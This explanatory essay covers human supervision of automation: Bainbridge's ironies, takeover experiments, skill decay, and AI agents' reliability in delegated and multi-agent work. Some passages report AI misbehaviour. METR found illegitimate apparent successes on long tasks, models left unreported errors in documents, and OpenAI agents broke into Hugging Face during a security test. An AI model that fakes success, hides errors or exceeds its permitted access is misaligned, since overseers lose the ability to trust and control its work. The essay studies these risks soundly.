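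A rule that makes sense for one car in difficulty can be dangerous when it stops 100 cars on main roads. The stoppage also created a queue for help. 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that one passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service, and Gioino (2026) reports that some people were stuck for up to two hours. But a passenger quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) got through in seconds with the emergency button, opened the door and walked away.

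Baidu suspended the service in Wuhan the next day and restarted it in outlying districts about four months later. As of early September, it had not publicly explained the cause in detail or said what it had changed, so the reported cause, a lost connection, remains unconfirmed. A draft national safety standard, completed in June, would require driverless cars to handle such situations with their own software when the connection or the remote help fails. Each car would then depend less on a control room, but every car in a fleet could still make the same mistake.

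## Can people who only supervise still take over?

Waymo's remote helpers fell behind in San Francisco because too many cars needed them at once. But a supervisor who has lost track of the work, or no longer knows how to do it, may be unable to handle even a single fault. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in 1983 that automation tends to cause both problems. She wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemicals and power, where operators in a control room regulate temperatures, flows and pressures.

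### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and wants to eliminate them, so automates as much as possible. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, plus watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Some of those failures come from the designer's own mistakes.

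Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot the target and swung back and forth around it. An experienced operator who has only watched for a long time may start overshooting again, and then can't easily tell whether a swing in the readings comes from the fault or from their own last correction. The process is also probably behaving strangely if a person has to take over, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

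The knowledge needed to diagnose a fault also fades. People remember what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. According to Bainbridge, some people worried that the automated plants of her day relied on supervisors who had previously run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. If so, an automated plant's early record will overstate its safety. Its first supervisors may handle failures well for years, and managers may conclude that the arrangement is safe before anyone without manual experience has faced a serious failure.

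Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. A supervisor who responds to an alarm may have to act before getting that feel.

People cannot solve this by watching constantly. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention for only about half an hour on something where very little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, and someone has to notice if the alarms stop working. To keep operators alert, some managers make them write readings in a log, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

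Checking the automation's decisions is no easier. A computer may account for more factors than a person can, and decide faster, so a supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is unclear what the supervisor should compare the results with.

Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. For example, a controller might keep the level in a tank steady by adjusting the inflow. The process normally uses 60 litres a minute, and the inlet can supply 100. A leak starts and grows by one litre per minute each minute. For 40 minutes the controller keeps opening the inlet, and the level on the screen doesn't change. Then the inlet is fully open, the level starts to fall, and the supervisor takes over a tank that is already leaking 40 litres a minute. Someone adjusting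 the inlet by hand would probably have wondered much earlier why they had to open it so far. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems monitor for such unusual movements and that they "fail obviously" instead of getting gradually worse.

### Failures too fast for anyone

Bainbridge still wants some responses to be automatic. Some failures develop within a few seconds and without warning. Even an operator who had followed the process closely could not help, so the response has to be automatic, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says nobody should build the process. She also favours automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and cheap.

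She is mainly concerned with processes that people cannot simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight. When a failure leaves operators a little time, they can use it well only if they have practised the first response so often that they hardly need to think. When they have several minutes, they can work out what is happening.

Bainbridge suggests maintaining these skills by letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or by training them on simulators. Neither is a complete solution. Simulators cannot reproduce unforeseen faults, so training for such faults has to teach general strategies. Written procedures also have gaps, and she finds it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. She concludes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators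 rarely need to intervene.

*Ironies of Automation*, a five-page paper that draws on other people's research, explains why a supervisor might fail to take over. It does not measure how often this happens or how much worse supervisors do than people who have been working by hand.

### Experiments on taking over

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested part of the argument in 1995. They asked students to make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend or choose an action. The researchers varied how much control the students kept, and then the expert system failed.

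Students who had left more of the task to the system generally took longer to decide after it failed. They also had less *situation awareness*, meaning knowledge of what was happening around them and what it implied. Partial automation did less harm than full automation. The students did not report a lower workload when the system did more. Endsley and Kiris thought the students probably lost awareness because they had gone from actively working with information to passively receiving it.

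A later experiment that Endsley helped run had a different result. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) compared many ways of dividing a fast-changing control task between a person and a computer. More automation went with better routine performance and, if anything, better awareness, but it made almost no difference to how well people did once they had to work by hand again.

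Single experiments disagreed, so a team of psychologists led by Linda Onnasch combined 18 of them in a 2014 meta-analysis. They found that systems with a higher degree of automation (DOA) do better while the automation works and worse when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this pattern the *lumberjack effect* in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, because taller trees fall harder. A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more of a task or takes over a later stage of it, such as choosing an action instead of only displaying information.

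The meta-analysis ranked the versions in each experiment by degree of automation and compared this ranking with the results. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine performance, on a scale where +1 means results always improved with more automation and −1 means they always got worse. It was −0.34 for performance after a failure and −0.29 for situation awareness.

Only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people performed after the automation stopped working, so the evidence on failures is limited. Five of those nine found that more automation made this performance worse. The correlations describe the order of the results, not the size of the differences, so a plant manager can't use them to predict whether a supervisor would take 5% longer to respond or five times as long.

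The researchers also looked separately at six experiments in which the automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The correlation with performance after a failure was −0.90, which suggests that people should keep making some of the decisions if they may have to take over. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because people who choose an action have to think about the situation first. The recommendation is plausible, but there is very little evidence for it. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a failure, and the researchers formed the group after seeing the data.

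### Do professional crews behave the same way?

Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, who studies nuclear plant operators in Norway, doubt that the results of these experiments apply to professionals. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students. In one of those four, military personnel did a task outside their expertise.

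Those four experiments give the lumberjack effect little support. With more automation, airline pilots in a full simulator did better in routine work, and the military personnel did worse. Neither the air traffic controllers nor the participants in the fourth experiment showed a significant difference on any measure. However, only the study of controllers measured performance after a failure. The method also counts every statistically insignificant difference as zero, so a small experiment will often score zero even if the effect is real.

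Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full plant simulator. Eight crews worked through test procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with a computer that carried out more or less of the procedure. A valve then failed to close. The crews with more automation handled this no worse than the others, and by the researchers' measure, their situation awareness improved with automation by a large amount. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), Jamieson and Skraaning attribute their doubts to several simulator studies.

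Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect. They have five objections.

1. The computer that ran the procedures never failed. The valve belonged to the plant, and a working computer might well help a crew deal with a broken valve.
2. The awareness measure asked operators which readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
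3. The operators themselves reported feeling more out of touch with more automation, and the researchers gave this little weight.
4. Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference.
5. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so nobody could compare it with performance after a failure.

The objection about the valve matters most for whether supervisors can take over, because crews whose assistant still works are not in the position of a supervisor whose automation has just stopped. The finding is still useful, since broken equipment is a common problem in real plants, and automating the procedures did not obviously make crews worse at handling it.

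The experiment also had too few crews to rule out moderate effects. With eight crews, a standard comparison of two conditions would miss a real difference of half a standard deviation about three times in four. The experiment could detect large effects, and Jamieson and Skraaning did find one on their awareness measure.

Expertise may also explain part of the disagreement. Licensed operators have years of knowledge about their plant and work in crews, so one person may notice what another has missed. A student who has practised an invented task for an hour or two has only the current situation to go on. The tasks also differed. The nuclear crews were following a procedure step by step and had little else to attend to, which probably made it easier to keep track of what the computer was doing.

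Jamieson and Skraaning also object that "degree of automation" may be a poor way to describe a complicated workplace. They cite airlines that based policies on a fixed ranking of automation levels, then dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that don't fit such a ranking. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found such levels useful, and nobody said yes.

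They are right that experiments on students cannot predict how much worse an experienced crew will do at a particular plant. But their own results do not show that professionals can easily take over when automation fails. Wickens and colleagues also consider the question open for real workplaces, although they still think the effect is real.

### Do people lose the skill itself?

Laboratory experiments on taking over from automation are too short for people to lose an established skill, so they usually show what happens when people lose track of a situation. Evidence on lost skill has to come from people who have worked with automation for months or years.

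During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. A 2025 study in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after clinics introduced it. Gan and Gan (2026) report in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of about a fifth.

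The doctors may have become less skilled, but the study was observational and can't show this by itself. The detection rate could have fallen as far if the later patients had fewer adenomas. The doctors may also have put less effort into examinations without AI, perhaps because they had got used to waiting for the marks on the screen. Lost skill and lower effort would need different remedies, since practice may not help a doctor who can still recognise an adenoma but is looking less carefully.

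A controlled experiment can rule out some of these explanations. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) studied programmers who were learning an unfamiliar software library, a collection of ready-made code. AI assistance could reduce what they learned, but the effect depended on how they used it. Gan and Gan point out that the experiment doesn't show how quickly experienced programmers lose an old skill, because it studied people forming a new one. The result matters for Bainbridge's worry about later generations, because people who learn a job with automation may never acquire their predecessors' skills.

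Two studies tested experienced pilots. In one, which tested 126 randomly chosen airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor than total flying experience of how well they flew a precise approach by hand. In the other, pilots who relied on automation kept their ability to handle the controls better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. A broader review found that cognitive skills fade faster than physical ones. A supervisor who can still operate the controls may therefore be unable to work out what to do with them. These studies don't prove that automation caused the differences, since pilots who fly by hand more often may have been better at it to begin with.

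Regulators have acted on the problem without waiting for proof. In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later a government auditor found that the agency had limited means of determining how often pilots did so. American rules for nuclear reactor operators are stricter. To keep an active licence, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. Anyone who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning.

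### How much skill should an organisation keep?

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, modelled this problem mathematically. In the model, an organisation uses an automated checker to find errors, for example in changes to important software. The checker sometimes stops working, and staff then have to find the errors themselves. Gan and Gan call the staff's ability to do this *verification capacity*.

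In the model, the people and the checker together give each piece of work a score for how suspicious it looks. The scores of sound work follow a bell curve. The scores of faulty work follow the same curve, shifted upwards by *d′* standard deviations. The organisation flags everything above a certain score, which it sets so that it wrongly flags 5% of sound work. That score is 1.645 standard deviations above the average for sound work, so the share of faulty work it detects is:

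detection = Φ(*d′* − 1.645)

Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. If *d′* is 1.645, the organisation detects half of the errors. The model assumes that people and the checker provide independent evidence, which adds up as follows:

*d′*² = 0.25 + *K* + *G*

The 0.25 is what people can contribute without special training, and *K* is the staff's expertise. *G* is the checker's contribution, which drops to zero when the checker fails. Expertise fades by 15% per period unless practice or training replaces it. Practice costs money because people work more slowly than the automation. The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises its total cost, including all the harm from errors it misses.

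The table shows what three organisations choose to keep after a long time without a failure. The organisations differ only in the quality of their checkers.

| Checker | *G* | Expertise kept, *K* | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2.25 | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 6.25 | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
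| Strong | 16 | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

With the strong checker, *d′*² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so *d′* is about 4.1 and the organisation finds almost every error. When the checker fails, *d′*² drops to 0.73 and *d′* to about 0.85, so the organisation finds about one error in five. Its staff had stopped practising on routine work because their expertise hardly improved the results while the checker was working. The organisation rebuilds that expertise during the failure, but the errors it has already missed may have caused harm.

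This happens in the model even though managers foresee the loss of skill and count all of the harm. The strong checker also makes the organisation better off overall. With it, the organisation misses 8.8% of errors in the long run, compared with 15.0% with the weak checker. But when the checker fails, the organisation misses 41.3% of errors, compared with 23.0%. It has become more reliable overall but more brittle, like the improved night-time production line described earlier. If managers ignore some of the harm, they keep even less expertise. An organisation with the medium checker would detect 50% of errors when the checker first fails if it bore all of the harm, but only 23% if it bore 30% of the harm.

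### Why training cannot wait for the failure

Suppose a regulator requires staff to find at least half of the errors throughout any failure of the checker. We can use the formulas to calculate how much expertise the organisation must have when the failure begins.

1. Detecting half of the errors requires *d′* = 1.645, so *d′*² must be about 2.71.
2. Untrained people contribute 0.25, so expertise must supply the other 2.46.
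3. Suppose expertise fades by 10% a month, and training that starts when the checker fails first helps four months later. The existing staff must then meet the standard for this month's decisions and for those of the next three months.
4. By the last of these decisions, only 0.9³, or 72.9%, of the original expertise is left. The organisation must therefore start with 2.46 ÷ 0.729, or about 3.37.

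At that level the staff would detect about 60% of errors on the first day and 50% by the last of the four decisions. The organisation with the strong checker has an expertise of 0.48, about a seventh of what it needs. Retraining people after a failure cannot improve the decisions they make before the training takes effect. The staff would need less expertise if a training course had already begun, or if working without the checker kept them in practice.

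The organisation could get through a failure more cheaply by delaying the work, using a second checker or accepting more false alarms. If it flagged 20% of sound work instead of 5%, the staff with the strong checker would detect 50.6% of errors on the first day instead of 21.5%, without any more expertise. But they would also have to investigate four times as many false alarms when they had lost their main tool.

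Gan and Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from a real workplace. In the table, the checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, often for several periods in a row. Most companies would replace such an unreliable tool. If the checker failed less often, an organisation that minimised its expected cost would have even less reason to keep people in practice.

The main result depends on the checker doing some of the work that people would otherwise do. It could fail to hold if better tools made experts more useful, or if people learned as much by working with the tools as by working alone. No one has established how fast this kind of expertise fades. Even a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases is too imprecise to detect the loss over one period, so an organisation might not notice the decline from one test to the next.

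### What supervision can replace

Supervision can replace oversight of each operation when a fault is easy to see, there is enough time to respond, and the supervisor still knows what to do. These conditions held for Delta's staff when their weight-and-balance software failed. The operators at Three Mile Island had more than two hours to respond, but a misleading light kept them from realizing that a valve was open.

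Many small faults do not leave a remote supervisor enough time to step in. A Toyota team leader has only seconds to straighten a bracket, and a supervisor in a distant control room could easily spend that long finding out which bracket is crooked. A leader who moved to the control room could no longer make most of those corrections, however skilled they remained.

Keeping supervisors skilled may be much cheaper than keeping a person at every step. Suppose a company replaces ten attendants with two supervisors, and each supervisor spends one shift in ten working beside the machines. Those shifts add up to a fifth of one person's time, and the company employs eight fewer people. Nobody knows whether one shift in ten would be enough, and the answer probably differs between clearing jams and diagnosing rare faults. Simulators or exercises might work as well as real shifts for some tasks.

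Even with practice, the two supervisors would have to find out what a machine had been doing before its alarm sounded, and they could not clear ten jams at once. If they also have to approve every step, they may start approving without checking. A company that wants to rely on supervision therefore has to design its machines so that most faults are corrected automatically, can safely be left for a while, or stop the machine without much loss. Its supervisors then have time for the few that remain.

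## Can AI agents supply the missing local judgement?

Conventional automation corrects only the faults its designers foresaw. A warehouse program can reject a stock record with a negative quantity because someone wrote a rule for that, but it may accept a record that puts 40 pianos on a shelf built for shoes. An AI agent might notice the problem without a specific rule, look up the delivery note and find that a clerk had typed the wrong product code.

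If agents can supply local judgement at every step, a company could remove its staff and still absorb most of its small faults. In the branching model, *a* is the share of faults absorbed, whether by people or by agents. But agents also make mistakes, so they help only if they correct more faults than they add.

### What agents can already do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months. A person can correct most small faults in minutes, so task length is no longer much of an obstacle for agents.

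An agent that works alone needs to succeed more than half the time, though. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* compares the usual 50% horizon with the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In METR's report of May 2026, the best public models had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours. Across models, the 80% horizon is four to ten times shorter, and the gap does not seem to close as models improve. At the same ratio, the 27-hour figure would become roughly three to seven hours. METR also reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. In a live operation, a fault that an agent only appears to have fixed can do more harm than one it reports as unsolved.

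Models do less well on tasks whose results can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Repairs to many small faults are easier to check, since the line either runs after a jam is cleared or doesn't. Deciding whether to keep running a machine that sounds slightly wrong is closer to the kind of judgement that is hard for models.

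Benchmarks may also overstate what agents can do. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times longer than the one OpenAI found in its internal work, and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam is arguing against forecasts of very rapid progress, and his ratios depend on how he matched the models, but the gap would still matter if the ratios were five times too large.

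The best workplace evidence in favour of agents comes from a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers and counted their pull requests, or proposed code changes. By April 2026, the number per developer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of the changes as AI-authored. The share of changes that undid an earlier one fell slightly.

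Over the same period, the company moved much of its checking from people to AI. The share of changes that at least one other person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of changes also tripled, so if both comparisons start from the same months, the number that no other person reviewed rose about ninefold. Yet the researchers found no sudden drop in quality.

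This is close to a test of removing people from detailed work, and the result is encouraging. But we can't tell whether the AI reviewers caught what people used to catch or whether human reviews never caught much. About half of all changes received only a silent approval from a person, both before and after. He and colleagues also warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. Even with a steady share of bad changes, staff have more of them to deal with, and reversals per developer rose by about 40%.

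Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain was not statistically significant. This may be because newer repositories use more modern technology, or because work on old code depends more on things that long-serving staff know but haven't written down. If the second explanation is right, agents would help least with work that relies heavily on local knowledge.

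### How errors compound

A familiar argument against relying on agents for long tasks is that small error rates compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of getting 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that nobody corrects them. If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but finds and repairs half of those errors before going on, its chance of finishing without an uncorrected error rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs 90% of them, the chance is 90%, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors.

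METR's results do not fit the simple formula either. If an agent had the same chance of failing in every hour of work, its 50% horizon would be about three times its 80% horizon. It is actually four to ten times as long, so agents do better on long tasks than their record on short ones would predict. Part of the reason may be that agents correct their own mistakes. Tasks also differ in difficulty, and an agent may fail some short ones however often it tries.

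Checking part-way through works only if the checker can recognise an error at that point. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes this argument formally. An early error makes errors more likely in everything that follows, unless checks limit that effect to the work done before the next inspection. But the quality of some tasks depends on how all the parts fit together, and a checker cannot judge that from a half-finished result. For example, a checker can easily spot a misplaced bracket straight away, but may not see a flaw in a delivery schedule until there is nowhere to send the last lorry.

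### Damage in long delegated work

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested what happens when nobody checks a model's work. The researchers gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography. In one task, a model had to split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would restore the original exactly, so the researchers could measure the damage without judging the edit itself.

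After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost 25% of the content on average. Most of the damage came from a few serious errors, which the models did not report. Giving four of the models basic tools for reading, writing and running code made the results slightly worse. Python code was the exception, as 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

The damage slowed, on average, after the first round trip. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the models, lost 3.2% of the content in that trip. At that rate it would have kept 72% after ten, but it kept 81%. One reason may be that the edits repeated, and details already lost could not be lost again.

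Short trials also poorly predicted how well agents did on longer work. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both kept about 91% of the content after two edits, but after 20 edits GPT-5 kept 48% and Kimi K2.5 kept 64%. A company that compares agents only in a short trial could therefore choose the wrong one for longer work.

The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones would probably do better. The experiment also had no step for correcting errors between edits, which a well-designed system would include. It is good evidence that small faults accumulate when an agent's work goes uncorrected, but the 25% figure is not a forecast for current agents.

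### Errors that pass between agents

Companies often divide work among several agents, each of which uses the previous one's output. A later agent could catch an earlier agent's mistake or build on it.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built a chain of four agents to write financial reports. The first extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote the text, and the fourth reviewed it without seeing the filings. The researchers planted 346 wrong figures after the first stage and tracked them. In their example, the first agent gives Boeing's costs as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second uses the wrong figure to calculate a rise that never happened, the third attributes the rise to supply problems, and the fourth approves the well-argued paragraph.

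The agents' final reports still contained 61% of the planted errors when nothing checked the figures. Running a program at the end to compare the figures with reference data reduced this only to 58%, but running it at every handover reduced it to 16%.

The comparison between the last two is somewhat unfair, because the program at the end could flag an error but had no later agent to pass the correction to. The results at each handover are more informative. The program caught 75% of the planted errors at the first handover, 52% at the second and 11% at the third, because each agent had buried the original number deeper in its own work. This supports correcting faults where they arise. The results also show how much a checking agent depends on having something to check against, since the reviewing agent had only the text and could judge whether the report was consistent but not whether it was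 true.

With the checks, average quality fell from 4.44 to 3.93 on a five-point scale. In about a third of the cases where the program caught an error, the next agent removed the wrong figure without adding the right one, leaving a gap in the report. The experiment used older, mostly small models, and its figures had known correct values, which many workplaces lack.

In other systems, agents discuss a problem over several rounds. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models how a single false claim spreads among them. In each round, an agent that accepts the claim may pass it to any agent that reads its messages, and may also drop the claim itself. The claim spreads if the chance of passing it on, multiplied by a measure of how closely the agents are connected, exceeds the chance of dropping it. This threshold corresponds to λ = 1 in the branching model.

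The researchers fitted this model to experiments with four arrangements of agents. An agent's chance of passing on a false claim was between 37% and 92% per round, while its chance of dropping the claim was never above 2.5%. By the end, an average of at least 82% of the agents had accepted the claim. So the agents did almost nothing to stop the error by themselves. The researchers then added software that traces each claim to its origin and intervenes when a false one starts to spread. It kept the claim from taking hold in at least 89% of runs. The researchers planted the false claims themselves, so the experiments show how errors spread among agents but not how often agents produce them.

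The arrangement of the agents matters too. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports error amplification of 1.0 for a single agent, 17.2 for several independent agents and 4.4 for several agents with a central coordinator. All the systems had the same total reasoning budget, so each agent in a group had less to work with. The study found no clear relationship between error amplification and overall performance, so the 17.2 does not mean that independent agents perform 17 times worse.

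### When the checker makes the same mistake

A simple way to check an agent is to ask it again, or to ask a copy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has data on how well that might work. It gave 18 models 136 groups of four similar questions, 544 in all. Most people find the questions easy, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

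The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. In a stricter test, a model had to answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. The same five models passed this test for 86% of the groups on average, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed it for 92.4%.

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been independent, it would have answered all 16 questions correctly for only about 70% of the groups. It did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions, which it got wrong nearly every time. It scored 97.8% on individual questions with one try and 97.9% when any correct answer in four tries counted, so asking it again would reveal almost none of its mistakes. For the other four models, taking the best of four tries would remove between a third and two-fifths of the failures, but only if there were a separate way to identify the right answer.

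Using another company's model helps only to a limited extent, because different models tend to fail on the same questions. When at least three models failed in the same group of questions, 61% of the wrong answers were to a single question, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had been on a random question. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of a question about space. Two agents from different suppliers can therefore share a blind spot, creating the same kind of common-cause failure as a single central rule.

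Visual errors account for about 73% of the wrong answers, most commonly misjudging a position, direction or path and miscounting objects. More reasoning does little to prevent these errors. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the stricter test from 55% to 98% for mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% for visual ones. This suggests that a general-purpose agent is better suited to correcting a stock record than to noticing a crooked bracket in a photograph. A factory could give the agent a sensor that measures the bracket's position, but someone would first have to foresee that brackets might be crooked.

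The researchers chose questions that some model had already failed, so the error rates are higher than in everyday work. The models also had no tools. Under similar conditions, a single person answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, less than the best models scored on the whole test. Nobody measured whether people would be right 16 times in a row.

But people and models tended to fail at different things. People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematics and logic, roughly the opposite of the models. A person and an agent who check each other's work may therefore catch more mistakes than two agents or two people would.

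### Agents as first responders

When an important program fails at night, an alarm usually wakes an engineer. Boris Tane, who has founded a company to change this, argues that agents can now do most of the work of responding. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes his proposal that agents investigate every alarm, fix what they can, and call a person only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already assembled. An agent can start reading the logs within seconds, so this would avoid much of the delay that comes with distant supervision.

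Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures, expects that some teams will adopt the proposal and that agents will fix many incidents. He worries about incidents that an agent can't handle but tries to fix anyway. An engineer who arrives later then has to understand both the original fault and the agents' changes, perhaps while the agents are still making more. He also thinks agents are harder to predict than human colleagues. He gives the example of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test in July 2026. The agents were pursuing their goal, but in a way that would have been unreasonable for a human colleague.

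Both men expect agents to fix most incidents, but they disagree about what agents will do with the rest. Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents a year, and an engineer needs an hour to fix each. Agents fix 950 of them in five minutes each, call an engineer promptly for 40, and make the last ten worse. The 950 quick fixes save about 870 hours, so total disruption falls unless the last ten incidents last an average of about 87 hours longer than they would have without agents.

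That is a lot of extra time, and Tane's proposal would probably reduce the average disruption. But it could make the worst incident of the year much worse, especially if an agent destroys data that nobody can restore. The engineers would also get less practice. They would see 50 incidents a year instead of 1,000, and nearly all 50 would be difficult, which is the situation Bainbridge described.

In the AWS outage, an agent might have recognised that the health checks were removing working servers, which a fixed rule could not do, but it might also have tried something more drastic. Hochstein describes a plausible scenario but does not estimate how often it would happen. A useful test would count the live incidents that agents make worse as well as those they fix.

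Woods also warns, in the slides *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025), that agents can be "strong and wrong" after conditions change. Such an agent does what would be right in the situation it assumes, but the real situation is different. Greater capability then makes the mistake more harmful.

He draws on a study of 18 aviation incidents and accidents by Rayo and colleagues. In some, one automatic system compensated for another's fault and put the aircraft in a state that was even harder for the crew to recover from. Systems meant to deal with failures sometimes failed themselves, or gave false alerts that led crews to do the wrong thing. Crews were central to resolving such problems, which they did by changing which systems were in control.

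The aircraft did not use modern AI agents, which can explain their actions and answer questions. The researchers studied only flights on which something went wrong, so the findings show how automation can hinder a crew but not how often it does. Woods wants designers to show people what each agent will do next, and to test whether people and agents can still work together after a disruption. Most of the benchmarks above instead test a model alone on a task that does not change. Woods does not conclude that companies should avoid agents.

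### The patching failures of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several American banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages within days of each other. AI contributed to at least some of them by creating urgent work for staff, rather than by running the systems that failed. AI models had found many security flaws in existing software, and staff were rushing to install the patches before attackers could use similar models to exploit the flaws.

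In *'A failure of implementation': AI played a key role in some outages*, Forlini (2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked badly installed patches to the NSA and banking outages. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase all had outages that week. Another newspaper she cites reported that the NSA and the banks' chief executives told Congress the same. The Associated Press reported that the director of national intelligence also blamed patching for the NSA's outage. Other failures that month had different causes. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage, and the FAA ground stop began with a router.

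Bank of America used 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams do not always have time to test every update fully.

Suppose a team can properly test 100 patches a week. One tested patch in 200 breaks something, compared with one untested patch in 20. With 100 patches a week, the team causes a failure about once a fortnight. If AI finds enough flaws to require 400 patches a week, and the team installs the other 300 untested, it causes more than 15 failures a week. The team has reached saturation, so four times as many patches lead to about 31 times as many failures, even though the AI has found only real flaws and every tester works as carefully as before.

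Faults like these arise because people are working at AI's pace. They need a different remedy from AI's own errors, such as those in Laban and colleagues' documents. A more accurate model would help with AI's own errors, but a model that found more real flaws would add to the team's backlog. The team needs more capacity to test, or a way to decide which patches can wait. Agents might do some of that testing, and so supply the judgement that people no longer have time for.

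The two kinds of fault are hard to separate. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that a model may lack information about what else a fix will break. He added that "the person approving the patch sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches." If that patch causes an outage, the model gave incomplete advice and the person approved it without checking. Forlini notes that it is unclear what information the AI tools gave the staff in these cases. The public evidence supports blaming hurried patching for some of the outages, but it doesn't show how much the AI's advice was to blame.

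People are also checking ordinary software work less thoroughly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes made without traceable AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those made with it. By June 2026, review comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 level for changes that used AI, and to 46% for those that did not. The decline in both groups suggests that reviewers have less time for all code, including what their colleagues write without AI. Fewer comments could also mean better code, but a reviewer with twice as many changes to read is likely to miss more.

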